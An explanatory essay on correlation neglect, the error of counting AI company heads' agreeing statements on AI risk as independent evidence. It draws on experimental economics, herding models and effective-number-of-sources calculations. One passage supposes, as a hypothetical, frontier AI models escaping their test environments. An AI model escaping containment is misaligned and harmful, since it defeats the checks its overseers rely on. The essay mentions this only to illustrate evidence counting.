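# Correlation neglect: when policymakers count AI executives' agreement as independent evidence

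## What is correlation neglect, and why does it matter when AI executives agree?

Correlation neglect is the error of treating reports that share a source, or share a mistake, as separate evidence. A person who makes it counts the shared part more than once and ends up surer than the evidence allows. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2013) take the news media as their prime example, because newspapers and television stations often draw on the same press agency and their audiences meet one story several times. In the published version, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) report that many of the people they tested failed to correct for this.

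Correlation neglect matters for AI policy because lawmakers and regulators learn much of what they know about the most advanced systems from a handful of company heads, who have several times all said much the same thing. Four such statements may amount to four pieces of evidence or to something closer to one, and policymakers who cannot tell which do not know how much to change their views. This is true whether the executives are warning of danger or offering reassurance.

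### Counting witnesses

Economists use the word "signal" for any report or observation that bears on an unknown fact. Suppose three newspapers report that a dam above a town has cracked. If each paper sent its own engineer to look, the reader has three signals. If all three printed the same agency dispatch, based on one engineer's inspection, the reader has only one. Enke and Zimmermann call an original report of this kind the base signal.

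Agreement alone does not show that signals depend on one another. Three careful engineers who inspect a dam without speaking to each other will usually agree, because they are examining the same structure. Their signals are independent given the truth if their errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. For example, if the dam is in fact sound, one engineer's false alarm does not make a second false alarm more likely. Each signal then counts in full as evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) builds its basic model on this assumption. Each person holds a private hint about the true state, and once that state is fixed, one person's hint reveals nothing about the next person's. Three engineers who use the same faulty gauge fail this condition, even if each inspects the dam separately.

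The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. An engineer who reports a crack in 75 of 100 cracked dams and in 25 of 100 sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 3. The reader multiplies the odds of a crack by that number, and does so again for every further independent signal. A person who only repeats the engineer has a likelihood ratio of 1, since he would say the same thing whatever the state of the dam. So:

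Three independent witnesses: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

One witness and two people who repeat her: 3 × 1 × 1 = 3

A reader who initially put the chance of a crack at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. A town might well evacuate at 75% and send another engineer at 25%. Someone who completely neglects the correlation would put the chance at 75% in both cases.

Most real cases lie between the two. A newspaper might reprint the dispatch and add a telephone call of its own. The reader should then count the dispatch once and the call as additional evidence, and can calculate how much to discount for a given overlap. A reader who counts the dispatch more than once will panic if the engineer behind it raised a false alarm, or relax too much if she missed a crack. In Enke and Zimmermann's model, a person who neglects correlation is right on average over many cases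 but moves too far toward the shared signal in each one. A government that makes this mistake would overreact to a run of warnings and then to a later run of reassurances.

### The executives and what they can see

Most of the statements discussed below come from four men. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude and which he founded with colleagues after leaving OpenAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. He stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and is now its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, runs SpaceX, which includes SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and SpaceXAI are frontier labs, meaning companies that train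 the most capable AI models.

Their public statements have clustered in three periods. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. In the years that followed, several company heads spoke more about AI's benefits and the downsides of heavy regulation than about catastrophe. Then on September 12, 2026, all four men endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

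Officials have good reason to listen to AI executives. A senator can try out a chatbot, but she cannot test an unreleased model, read a laboratory's internal incident reports, or see how much of its research the company has automated. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Hardly anyone outside those companies could check that belief. In September, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the labs, with offices, badges and company laptops, which suggests how little access outsiders had. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

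A listener who cannot check what a witness says will naturally ask whether other witnesses say it too. Agreement between competitors looks especially convincing, and insiders know it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on outside testing of AI systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the remark in a story about the executives' convergence on regulation. Rivalry makes such agreement somewhat more credible, since rivals have little reason to do each other favours, but it guards against only some kinds of dependence. Competitors can still read the same evidence, fear the same embarrassment and want the same law.

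### Why their statements may move together

The most innocent explanation is common information, evidence that several speakers have all seen. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give an example from investing. When interest rates rise, shares become less attractive, and many funds sell at about the same time without copying one another. They call this "spurious" herding and regard it as efficient, since everyone is responding sensibly to the same news. AI executives also share much of their information, because their researchers read the same papers, move between companies and train similar models by similar methods. If all four draw the same conclusion from one published result, that conclusion may be sound, but their agreement still counts as only one piece of evidence.

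It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the executives' evidence is shared. Each lab also runs private tests on its own systems. If four labs each saw their own model escape a test environment, that would be four observations, and their errors would be correlated only to the extent that the models and tests were similar. A listener who counts the four statements as one ignores this separate evidence, which is also a mistake.

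Counting signatures on a joint statement raises the same problem on a larger scale. The 1,171 employees work on different systems and presumably drew on what they had seen there, but they all signed one text. Some may not have meant their signatures as testimony. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. That is a reasonable motive, but an outsider learns little from it about what Schulman has seen.

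Speakers may also agree because disagreeing could hurt their reputations. The idea comes from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which argued that managers sometimes protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain the mechanism. Some managers have real insight and others are guessing, and neither a manager nor her employer knows which kind she is. Managers with insight tend to see the same thing, while the guessers' errors are unrelated. So if two managers make the same bad investment, the employer can conclude that both were able but unlucky, whereas a manager who makes it alone looks like a guesser. The second manager to choose therefore does best to copy the first, regardless of her own information, and so does every manager after her.

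Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required the able managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this requirement comes from a special assumption in the original model. Without it, herding appears even when each manager's private information is independent of the others', and it is certain to appear in a long enough sequence. So even if AI laboratories are independent and have independent evidence, their executives' statements can still influence one another.

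The model fits AI executives only loosely. In it, an investment pays off or fails, everyone sees the result, and an employer then revises her opinion of the manager. Nobody will soon be able to check an executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe this way. Musk and Altman also have no supervisor as a fund manager does, though they do answer to investors, legislators and staff they hope to keep. An executive who was alone in dismissing a danger that later proved real would have a harder time with all of these groups than one whose peers had made the same mistake.

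Speakers may also follow others in good faith, rather than for the sake of reputation, because they assume the others know something. Economists call the result an information cascade. Suppose that many people each have a private hint that is right 55% of the time, and that they choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Once one option leads by two, the next person does best to ignore her own hint and follow the lead, and so does everyone after her. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that the group settles on the wrong option with a probability of 0.434. A single person acting on her own hint would be wrong with a probability of 0.45, so the agreement of a hundred people is barely more reliable than one person's opinion. Cascades also break easily because they rest on so little information. An industry that swings from alarm to calm and back within a few years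 may have learned a lot in that time, or its agreement may never have had much evidence behind it.

The remaining explanation is shared interest, meaning that all the speakers would gain if listeners believed their common message. They need not coordinate or lie. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their calls would prove to be "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Reassurance can serve a shared interest just as well, since every company that sells AI gains when customers and legislators worry less.

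In the extreme case, every company would issue the same statement whether or not it was true. Each statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and so would four of them combined. Few statements are that uninformative. A call to slow down, for example, can cost the speakers revenue, which makes it more believable than a statement that costs them nothing.

All these causes can lead several prominent people to say roughly the same thing in public at roughly the same time. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that separating deliberate imitation from a common response to news is "easier said than done" and may be impossible, even in financial markets, where researchers have records of trades and prices. At best, they suggest, researchers can account for the effects of public news and check whether any clustering remains, but the cause of that remaining clustering is still hard to establish. With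 executives, a listener would need to know what each would have said if the others had kept quiet, and no public record contains that information.

### Two errors that resemble it

Correlation neglect is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's own view. An engineer who worries about AI, for example, might overestimate how many other engineers do. Correlation neglect is an error about how much evidence agreement provides, and it can happen even when the number of people who agree is known exactly. Anyone could verify that four executives endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but policymakers could still give that agreement too much weight by treating the four endorsements as independent.

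Trusting a biased source is a more closely related error. A listener who mistakes a lobbyist for a neutral expert gives too much weight to a single statement. Correlation neglect arises only when she combines several statements, and it can mislead her even if she has judged each one correctly. Both errors can occur when the speakers share an interest, but correcting one does not correct the other. Suppose a regulator sensibly discounts three executives' statements for self-interest, lowering the likelihood ratio of each from 3 to 2. If she then multiplies the three ratios, she gets 8. If the executives have the same motive and the same evidence, the right figure is close to 2.

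## How strong is the evidence that people double-count repeated information?

Some experiments on correlation neglect gave participants numbers with a known overlap, and others gave them articles or essays that repeated one expert's claim. The experiments with numbers measure the error more precisely. Those with articles or essays more closely resemble the situation of a senator listening to AI executives, but their results are harder to interpret.

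### Numbers with a known overlap

In Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment, participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Their information came from four simulated computers, A to D, each of which independently drew a random estimate from a bell curve centred on the true number.

Three more programs, called intermediaries, passed the estimates to the participants. One group received the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. For the other group, each intermediary averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer and passed on the average. Both groups also saw A's own estimate.

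In one round, the container held 10 items and the computers drew 12, 9, 10 and 0. The two groups saw:

Uncorrelated reports: 12, 9, 10, 0 (average 7.75)

Correlated reports: 12, 10.5, 11, 6 (average 9.88)

Both groups had the same information, so both should have answered 7.75. Participants with the correlated reports could recover the other three draws by doubling each intermediary's number and subtracting 12, which gives 9, 10 and 0. Averaging the four reports gave A's draw five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, because it made up all of one report and half of each of the others.

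Even with a hundred reports built in the same way, a plain average would still give A about half the weight, when it should get a hundredth. Enke and Zimmermann show that when the base signal is wrong, the expected error of a person who neglects correlation grows with the number of correlated signals.

They measured the error with the naivety parameter, χ:

χ = (answer − correct average) ÷ (plain average of the reports − correct average)

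In the round above, an answer of 7.75 has a χ of 0 and an answer of 9.88 has a χ of 1. The median answer among people with correlated reports was 9.2, and (9.2 − 7.75) ÷ (9.88 − 7.75) is 0.68. The formula comes from a model of a person who tries to recover each original draw but gets only part of the way:

inferred draw = χ × report + (1 − χ) × original draw

For example, if χ were 0.5, she would infer from the last intermediary's report of 6 that the computer had drawn 3, when it had drawn 0.

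Each participant answered ten such questions, and Enke and Zimmermann took the median of the ten values of χ as that person's score. They ran the experiment in several versions:

| Version | People per group | Median χ, correlated reports | Median χ, uncorrelated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 47 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Payment tripled | 47 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Four design features changed | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
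| Fewer computers | 47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Traders in a market | 144 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The participants who went wrong understood how the reports were produced. Enke and Zimmermann gave them a worked example and a diagram showing which computer fed which intermediary. Before starting, everyone had to correctly calculate what two of the intermediaries would report for a given set of draws, and Enke and Zimmermann excluded from the analysis people who clearly had not understood. The participants knew that A's draw was included in every report, but most of them still failed to take it out.

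Raising the maximum payment for an accurate answer from 10 euros to 30 barely changed the median χ. Enke and Zimmermann found in their 2013 working paper that participants with the higher stakes took about 19 seconds longer on a typical question but were no more accurate. Practice did not help either, which is less surprising because participants received no feedback between the ten rounds.

Participants would have learned little from feedback on a single round anyway. In the example, the container held 10 items, so the mistaken answer of 9.88 was closer to the truth than the correct inference of 7.75. This happened in four of the ten rounds, when the pull toward A's draw by chance offset part of the error in the average of all four draws. The cost of the error showed only over many rounds. In the main experiment, people with correlated reports earned 10.25 euros on average, compared with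 12.92 for people with uncorrelated reports. A policymaker who overreacts to a run of warnings may also turn out to be right, so the outcome alone would not show how well she had reasoned.

### Who makes the error, and when

People's scores varied widely, which the median does not show. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model that sorted the 94 people who had received correlated reports, at normal or tripled pay, into types. With two types, about 17% of people had a χ close to 0 and the other 83% had a χ of about 0.79. With three types, 14% were close to 0, 69% were at about 0.83, and the remaining 17% lay in between and gave very scattered answers. Removing the one or two answers closest to a person's median usually changed that median very little, so few people can have been switching between the right method and the wrong one.

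In 2013, Enke and Zimmermann attributed the error to limited ability. Participants with better school grades and higher scores on an IQ test of pattern recognition had a lower χ, although the two measures together explained less than a fifth of the variation. In the published version, Enke and Zimmermann argued instead that most participants could do the arithmetic, but that many approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex.

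The version with fewer computers supports the later explanation. Its instructions were otherwise the same, and the median χ fell to 0. Prompting people to think about what the intermediaries were doing also reduced the error sharply, even though the prompt gave no new information. But scores in the version with fewer computers varied more than in the main experiment (a standard deviation of 0.79 against 0.51), so some people still made large errors.

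If complexity is the main cause of double-counting, listeners should be better at judging a joint statement signed by four AI executives than four separate interviews in which the executives agree. Anyone can see that the statement is only one text, but the evidence behind the interviews probably overlaps only in part, which is harder to account for.

The size of the error also depends on how the experimenter presents the task. In the version with four changes, Enke and Zimmermann told participants in advance which numbers were likely, dropped the story about a container, changed the payment rule and sent all four estimates through intermediaries. The error persisted, but the median χ was 0.39 and the two groups' answers differed significantly in only seven of the ten rounds. We therefore can't assume that 0.68 would apply to a Senate committee.

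All these versions also used fairly strong correlations. In the main design, the errors in A's draw and in an intermediary's report have a correlation of about 0.7, and the errors of two intermediaries have a correlation of 0.5. Other economists have varied the strength of the correlation, using past returns on financial assets as signals. They found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals, but too little to weakly correlated ones. They explain this by a second error, overprecision, which means overrating how accurate a signal is. So a listener who ignores dependence may give the executives' agreement too little weight if their evidence overlaps only slightly.

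### Markets and newspaper forecasts

A market might eliminate the error, since traders who misjudge an asset lose money to those who judge it correctly. Enke and Zimmermann tested this with 288 people, who traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each asset was worth the number in the container. Everyone in a group received the same reports, which were correlated in half the groups and uncorrelated in the rest. After each of the ten rounds, the traders learned the true value and their own profit.

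Market prices reflected the traders' mistakes. In one round, the correct estimate was 7,232 and the simple average of the correlated reports was 4,888. The median closing price was 7,575 in the markets with uncorrelated reports and 6,250 in those with correlated reports. Prices differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds, and the gap remained in the last round.

Traders with a higher χ bought when prices were too high, sold when they were too low, and earned less. But complete neglect cost a trader only about 1% of what he started with, compared with no neglect, which may be one reason so few learned. The traders also couldn't learn new facts from each other, because they had all seen the same four numbers. Legislators who have all read the same executives' statements are in a similar position. They can correct each other's reasoning in debate, but they will get independent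 evidence only if they look elsewhere.

The 2013 working paper also includes a study with real news. Enke and Zimmermann asked 284 people to estimate how much the German economy would grow in 2012. One group read a newspaper article about a joint forecast, in which several research institutes pooled their information and predicted growth of 0.9%. Another group also read a second article, in which one of those institutes had predicted 1.3% a month earlier. The joint forecast already included that institute's view, and the first article named it as a participant, so the second article should not have changed readers' estimates.

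The median estimate was 0.82% in the group given one article and 1.1% in the group given both. The median was still 1.1% when the experimenters added a summary that pointed out the institute's part in the joint forecast. The participants evidently had the information they needed to spot the overlap but did not use it.

The working paper addresses several other possible explanations. Readers might have suspected that the joint forecast failed to reflect the single institute's view, but only two people (7% of those asked in the main version) said so. They might also have assumed that the experimenters would not hand out a useless article. Enke and Zimmermann tested this by giving another group a separate question about the labour market that only the second article could answer, so that it had an obvious purpose. This group's growth estimates were almost the same. However, no group read a second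 forecast from an institute outside the joint forecast, so it is hard to distinguish double-counting from a general habit of settling somewhere between the numbers one has just read.

### Claims that several writers repeat

Executives mostly make claims in words, and listeners have to decide how much to believe them. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied this situation through five online experiments, each with 240 participants in the United States.

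In the first study, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a named expert. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and a pessimistic article that cited a fifth. Another group read four optimistic articles that all cited the same expert, plus the pessimistic one. A baseline group read only one article on each side. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

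Four different experts raised agreement by 15 points over the baseline, which had one expert on each side, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. If readers had counted experts rather than articles, the repeated expert would have left agreement close to the baseline. Participants had not simply missed the repetition, since most could pick out the experts they had read about from a list of ten names, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every expert correctly.

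The other experiments changed one feature at a time. This table gives the rise in agreement over a baseline of one article on each side:

| What participants read | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles on Japan, with a question about sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
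| News articles on Japan, only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Journalists check their sources, so an expert cited by four of them may be unusually good, and readers could reasonably give her more weight. The Swedish experiment addressed this defence by using essays by students, who cannot check an economic foundation's claims, yet readers responded in the same way. Yousif and colleagues also put the same six facts in every optimistic essay, so reading four essays gave readers no more facts than reading one. Even so, they acknowledge that a reader might think the students all chose the source because it was the most persuasive one available.

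The fourth experiment compared what people believed about evidence with how they used it. Participants first said whether they would find several articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred a single source. Those who had chosen separate sources were then swayed almost as much by one source cited four times as by four different ones. A legislator may therefore know that repetition is not corroboration and still give repeated claims too much weight.

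How much people overcount repeated information is less certain, but the data fit a large error better than a complete failure to discount repetition. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people fail to distinguish agreement among separate sources from repetition of one source, but with 80 people in each group, they could easily have missed a partial adjustment. The 2-point difference in the first experiment has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so participants might have discounted the repeated expert by up to half of what four separate experts added. In each of the first four experiments, the repeated source had slightly less effect than the separate ones. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in the third experiment, the gap became significant, and it did so again when they repeated the experiment.

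### Why people noticed the shared witness to the bear

The bear experiment was the exception. Its articles reported that students had or had not seen a bear on a school campus. Agreement rose by 23 points when four articles relied on four different witnesses, but by only 4 points, not significantly different from the baseline, when all four relied on the same witness. So people do not simply count articles. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for questions that nobody can settle by direct observation, such as the future of an economy. The risk of catastrophe from AI would be an even clearer example of such a question.

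Another team of psychologists offers a different explanation, that participants in the first four experiments may have doubted the experts' independence rather than ignored repetition. Economists often work from the same official statistics, so a reader who learns that four of them agree may suspect that all four relied on the same data. She would then have some reason to give their agreement little more weight than one economist's opinion. She would not have that doubt about four people who had each seen a bear themselves.

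The team tested this in four experiments. The illusion appeared when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. People gave more weight to independent sources than to a repeated one when the researchers made clear that the sources had used separate data and compared people's confidence with a baseline in which equal numbers of reports supported and opposed the claim. People can evidently tell the two apart, at least when someone explains the difference.

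This explains why readers gave so little extra credit for there being four economists, but not why they gave so much more credit to one economist cited four times than to one cited once. Part of that gain may be legitimate if readers took each citation as a small endorsement, though the student essays gave them very little reason to. The two findings are compatible, since readers may respond in much the same way to independent sources and to copies, and so underrate agreement between independent sources and overrate agreement between copies.

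Policymakers haven't been told how much the AI executives' evidence overlaps, so they are in a situation like the ambiguous condition, in which the illusion appeared. They could give too little weight to what each executive has seen separately, or too much to what all the executives have read.

FORRT, which tracks replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the work of Yousif and colleagues, which failed. It was among the 138 studies that Boyce and colleagues (2023) covered in *Eleven years of student replication projects*. One failure in a student project is a modest reason to doubt five experiments with 1,200 participants in total, especially since the other psychologists also produced the illusion when they left the sources' independence unclear. But it is a reason to treat the numbers in the table as rough, and to rely more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

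### How executives' testimony differs from the experiments

The χ scale can detect double-counting only when reports differ. If all four computers had drawn 12, every report would have been 12, and the average would have been 12 with or without double-counting. Double-counting would then have affected only how sure people were of their answer, which the experiment did not measure. Similarly, when several AI executives give the same warning, the danger is that listeners become too certain.

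Enke and Zimmermann predict overconfidence in their model. A person who averages four correlated reports as if they were independent will think her estimate is as precise as an average of four independent draws, when its variance (a measure of how widely estimates scatter) is 75% larger. But the evidence that people become overconfident comes mainly from the experiments with articles, where the size of the effect is less certain.

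The participants, German students and American internet users, also differed from policymakers. They had no earlier opinions about imaginary containers and probably few about Swedish taxes, whereas senators and regulators usually have views on AI before an executive speaks. People with firm views may hardly change their minds, however many others agree. Research on real controversies such as climate change suggests that people who learn what millions of others think give those opinions too little weight. Better students made smaller errors in Bonn, so senior officials with expert staff might too, but only studies of officials can show whether they do.

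In the experiments with numbers, participants had a complete description of how the reports overlapped, so the results show that many people fail to use knowledge of an overlap when they have it. A listener to AI executives first has to suspect an overlap and then estimate its size with little information. She could double-count more, since the overlap may never occur to her, or she could give the executives too little weight, if she decides that all the companies want the same thing and ignores them all. No experimenter can assign her a χ, because nobody knows the correct answer from which to measure her error.

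Finally, the intermediaries in the experiment were computers, which have no motive to slant what they report. Two other versions of the Bonn experiment came closest to slanted testimony. In one, the intermediaries multiplied the draws of B, C and D by 1.5 before passing them on. The participants knew this, and almost all of them corrected for it, so the median χ was 0. In the other, Enke and Zimmermann kept the overlapping averages, but three more machines added a fixed number to them before the participants saw them. In the round with the draws 12, 9, 10 and 0, the machines added −6, so participants saw 12, 4.5, 5 and 0. The correct answer was still 7.75. A person who took the numbers at face value would have said 5.38, and one who removed the −6 but ignored the overlap would have said 9.88. The median answer was 9.

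So most participants corrected for the slant but still double-counted A's draw. A regulator would make a similar mistake if she discounted each executive's statement for self-interest and then treated the statements as independent. Her task would be harder, though, because the participants knew from their instructions exactly how much to subtract.

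## How much is agreement worth when the speakers depend on one another?

A regulator who suspects that several executives share evidence still has to decide how much to discount their agreement. If the executives are equally well informed and the evidence of any two overlaps to the same degree, the regulator can calculate the discount exactly. Their agreement counts as much as that of a smaller number of independent speakers, called the effective number of sources.

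### From four speakers to 1.6

The calculation requires the correlation between two speakers' errors, ρ (rho). When ρ is 0, knowing that one speaker is wrong does not help predict whether the other is. When ρ is 1, they always make the same mistake. Agreement that comes from both being right does not raise ρ.

Suppose that n people estimate the same number and a listener averages their estimates. Each person's error has the variance σ², and any two errors have the correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of n terms of σ², one per person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², two per pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

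(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent estimates of the same quality would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. The two averages are therefore equally reliable when:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this effective number in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Four executives with a ρ of 0.5 are worth 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. They are worth 2.3 if ρ is 0.25 and 1.2 if it is 0.8.

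Adding more speakers of the same kind helps very little. As n grows, m rises toward 1 ÷ ρ but never reaches it, so at a ρ of 0.5 no number of speakers is worth two independent voices, and a statement with 350 signatures would be worth 1.99. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Signatories of public statements, such as the extinction warning of 2023, often come from many organisations, so their ρ may be well below that of four company heads. At a ρ of 0.1, 350 signatures would be worth 9.7 independent voices.

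Who speaks next can therefore matter more than how many speak. If four executives have a ρ of 0.5, a fifth with the same overlap raises the effective number from 1.6 to 1.67. A fifth who is just as accurate but whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.6. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), the psychologist Robin Hogarth similarly found in 1978 that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate individuals.

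### Four warnings and four reassurances

The effective number, m, also applies to likelihood ratios. When errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio is proportional to 1 divided by the variance. So if all the speakers report the same thing, their joint ratio is one speaker's ratio raised to the power m. The 2012 paper *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* has a matching result for experts who state probabilities. In it, the accuracy of a group of similar experts is a multiple of one expert's accuracy. The multiple is the number of experts if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

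Suppose a senator puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Four executives then warn her of it, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, like the engineer's report on the dam. If ρ is 0.5, their joint ratio is 3 to the power 1.6, or 5.8. Her odds become 5.8 to 19, a probability of 23%. If the four executives reassure her instead, each with a ratio of ⅓, she divides her original odds by 5.8 and ends at 0.9%.

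| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of sources | Joint ratio of four warnings | Probability after four warnings | Probability after four reassurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81 | 81% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 39% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 23% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 14% | 1.7% |

If the true ρ is 0.5 and the senator assumes independence, her odds are too high by a factor of 14 after warnings and too low by the same factor after reassurances. The second error is easier to overlook because her 0.07% (about 1 in 1,500) and the correct 0.9% (about 1 in 110) both look small, though few people would board an aeroplane with either chance of crashing.

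Double-counting can make even true information harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who receive a recommendation from an AI system, such as a doctor whose software has read the same test results she has. If she treats the recommendation as independent and the software is not very capable, she may make worse decisions with it than without it. If she allowed for the overlap, the recommendation could never make her decisions worse.

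Every input to the table is illustrative. There is no agreed starting probability of catastrophe, the ratio of 3 is a convenient number, and nobody has measured ρ for AI executives. Measuring it would take many predictions by the same people on questions whose answers are now known. Executives make some testable predictions about AI's abilities, but their errors about next year's models might be more or less correlated than their errors about catastrophe.

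In other fields, researchers have found high correlations between experts' judgments. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. They also cite figures of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Such figures can overstate ρ. The *Time* figure, for instance, is a correlation between the forecasts themselves, so it includes agreement that came from being right. Taken at face value, correlations between 0.6 and 0.96 would make four speakers worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones.

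Broomell and Budescu also modelled what makes experts agree. The most important factor was how closely the pieces of information available to the experts were correlated with one another. When that correlation is high, even experts who weigh the information quite differently reach similar conclusions.

Even an accurate ρ would not fully settle the calculation, because the formula assumes estimates on a scale, whereas an executive either warns or does not. Suppose that in one case out of four all the executives rely on a single shared report, and that otherwise each has separate evidence. The correlation between any two executives is then 0.25. All four would warn in 42% of cases where the danger was real and 6.5% of cases where it was not. The joint ratio is 6.5 instead of the 12.3 in the table, and the senator should move to 25%, not 39%. Nearly all the unanimous false alarms come from the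 shared report, because independent speakers almost never raise the same false alarm.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates how quickly the risk of a unanimous mistake grows with correlation. Each of its 14 advisers is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying scores that determine whether each adviser is right, this happens about 5 times in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it happens 1.5 times in 100.

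### One essay and three endorsements

The formula also assumes the same correlation, ρ, between every pair of speakers. That assumption fails if one executive publishes an essay and three others endorse it. The value of each endorsement then depends on what the endorser would have done if the essay had been wrong.

Suppose the essay has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other three executives would have endorsed it whether or not it was right. Their endorsements add nothing, and the senator should move from 5% to 14%. Now suppose each endorser checks the essay against his own company's evidence, always endorses it if it is right, and refuses half the time if it is wrong. Each endorsement then has a ratio of 2. If the checks do not share errors, the joint ratio is 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24, and the senator should move to 56%. She sees the same four names in both cases. Endorsements that come close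 together, like those of September 12, 2026, leave little time for a fresh check, though each executive may have reached his view long before.

In an information cascade, the order of speaking matters too. Suppose that people choose in turn, as in the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, and that each person's hint is right 75% of the time. Ann goes first and follows her hint, so her choice has a ratio of 3. Bob makes the same choice if his hint agrees with hers and tosses a coin if it does not, so his agreement has a ratio of only 1.4. Carol and Dan then follow regardless of their hints, so their choices have a ratio of 1. The joint ratio for all four is 4.2, compared with 81 if each had independently followed their own hint.

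A group may also consult one central person before speaking. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) models experts who each average their own forecast with those of the people they talk to, and a listener who then averages the results without knowing who talked to whom. If everyone talks only to one central expert, the listener does best to ask 15 people. If ρ is 0 before anyone talks, those 15 are worth about 4.1 independent experts, and 350 people are worth about 4.0. The central forecast gets about half the weight in the final average, as computer A's draw did in Enke and Zimmermann's design. But if everyone consults the same number of people, the final average is as accurate as if nobody had talked.

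Repeated reports of one source remain a problem even when each reporter adds something new. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) gives an example in which many media outlets combine one insider's account with their own reporting. Averaging a large number of outlets cancels out their separate errors but not the insider's. A reader can correct for the insider's error if the outlets give the insider's account different weights and she knows those weights. Suppose the true figure is 10 and the insider says 20. Outlets that give 80% of the weight to their own reporting will average 12, and outlets that give it 40% will average 16, so the reader can solve for the true figure. Someone listening to AI executives might likewise compare those with a lot of evidence of their own and those with little, but she would be guessing at the weights, and four people are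 too few for their separate errors to cancel out.

### Motives and dissent

Correcting for shared interest can matter as much as correcting for overlap. Suppose a company would benefit from regulation, so its head would warn of danger 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. A senator thinks the danger is 5% likely and hears four such warnings. If she corrects for the motive but treats the warnings as independent, her estimate will rise to 21%. If she corrects only for an overlap of 0.5, it will rise to 23%. If she corrects for both, it will rise to 9%.

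This calculation assumes the listener knows how strongly the motive affects the speakers. If she is unsure, she could misjudge all four statements in the same direction, so her uncertainty in effect raises ρ as well.

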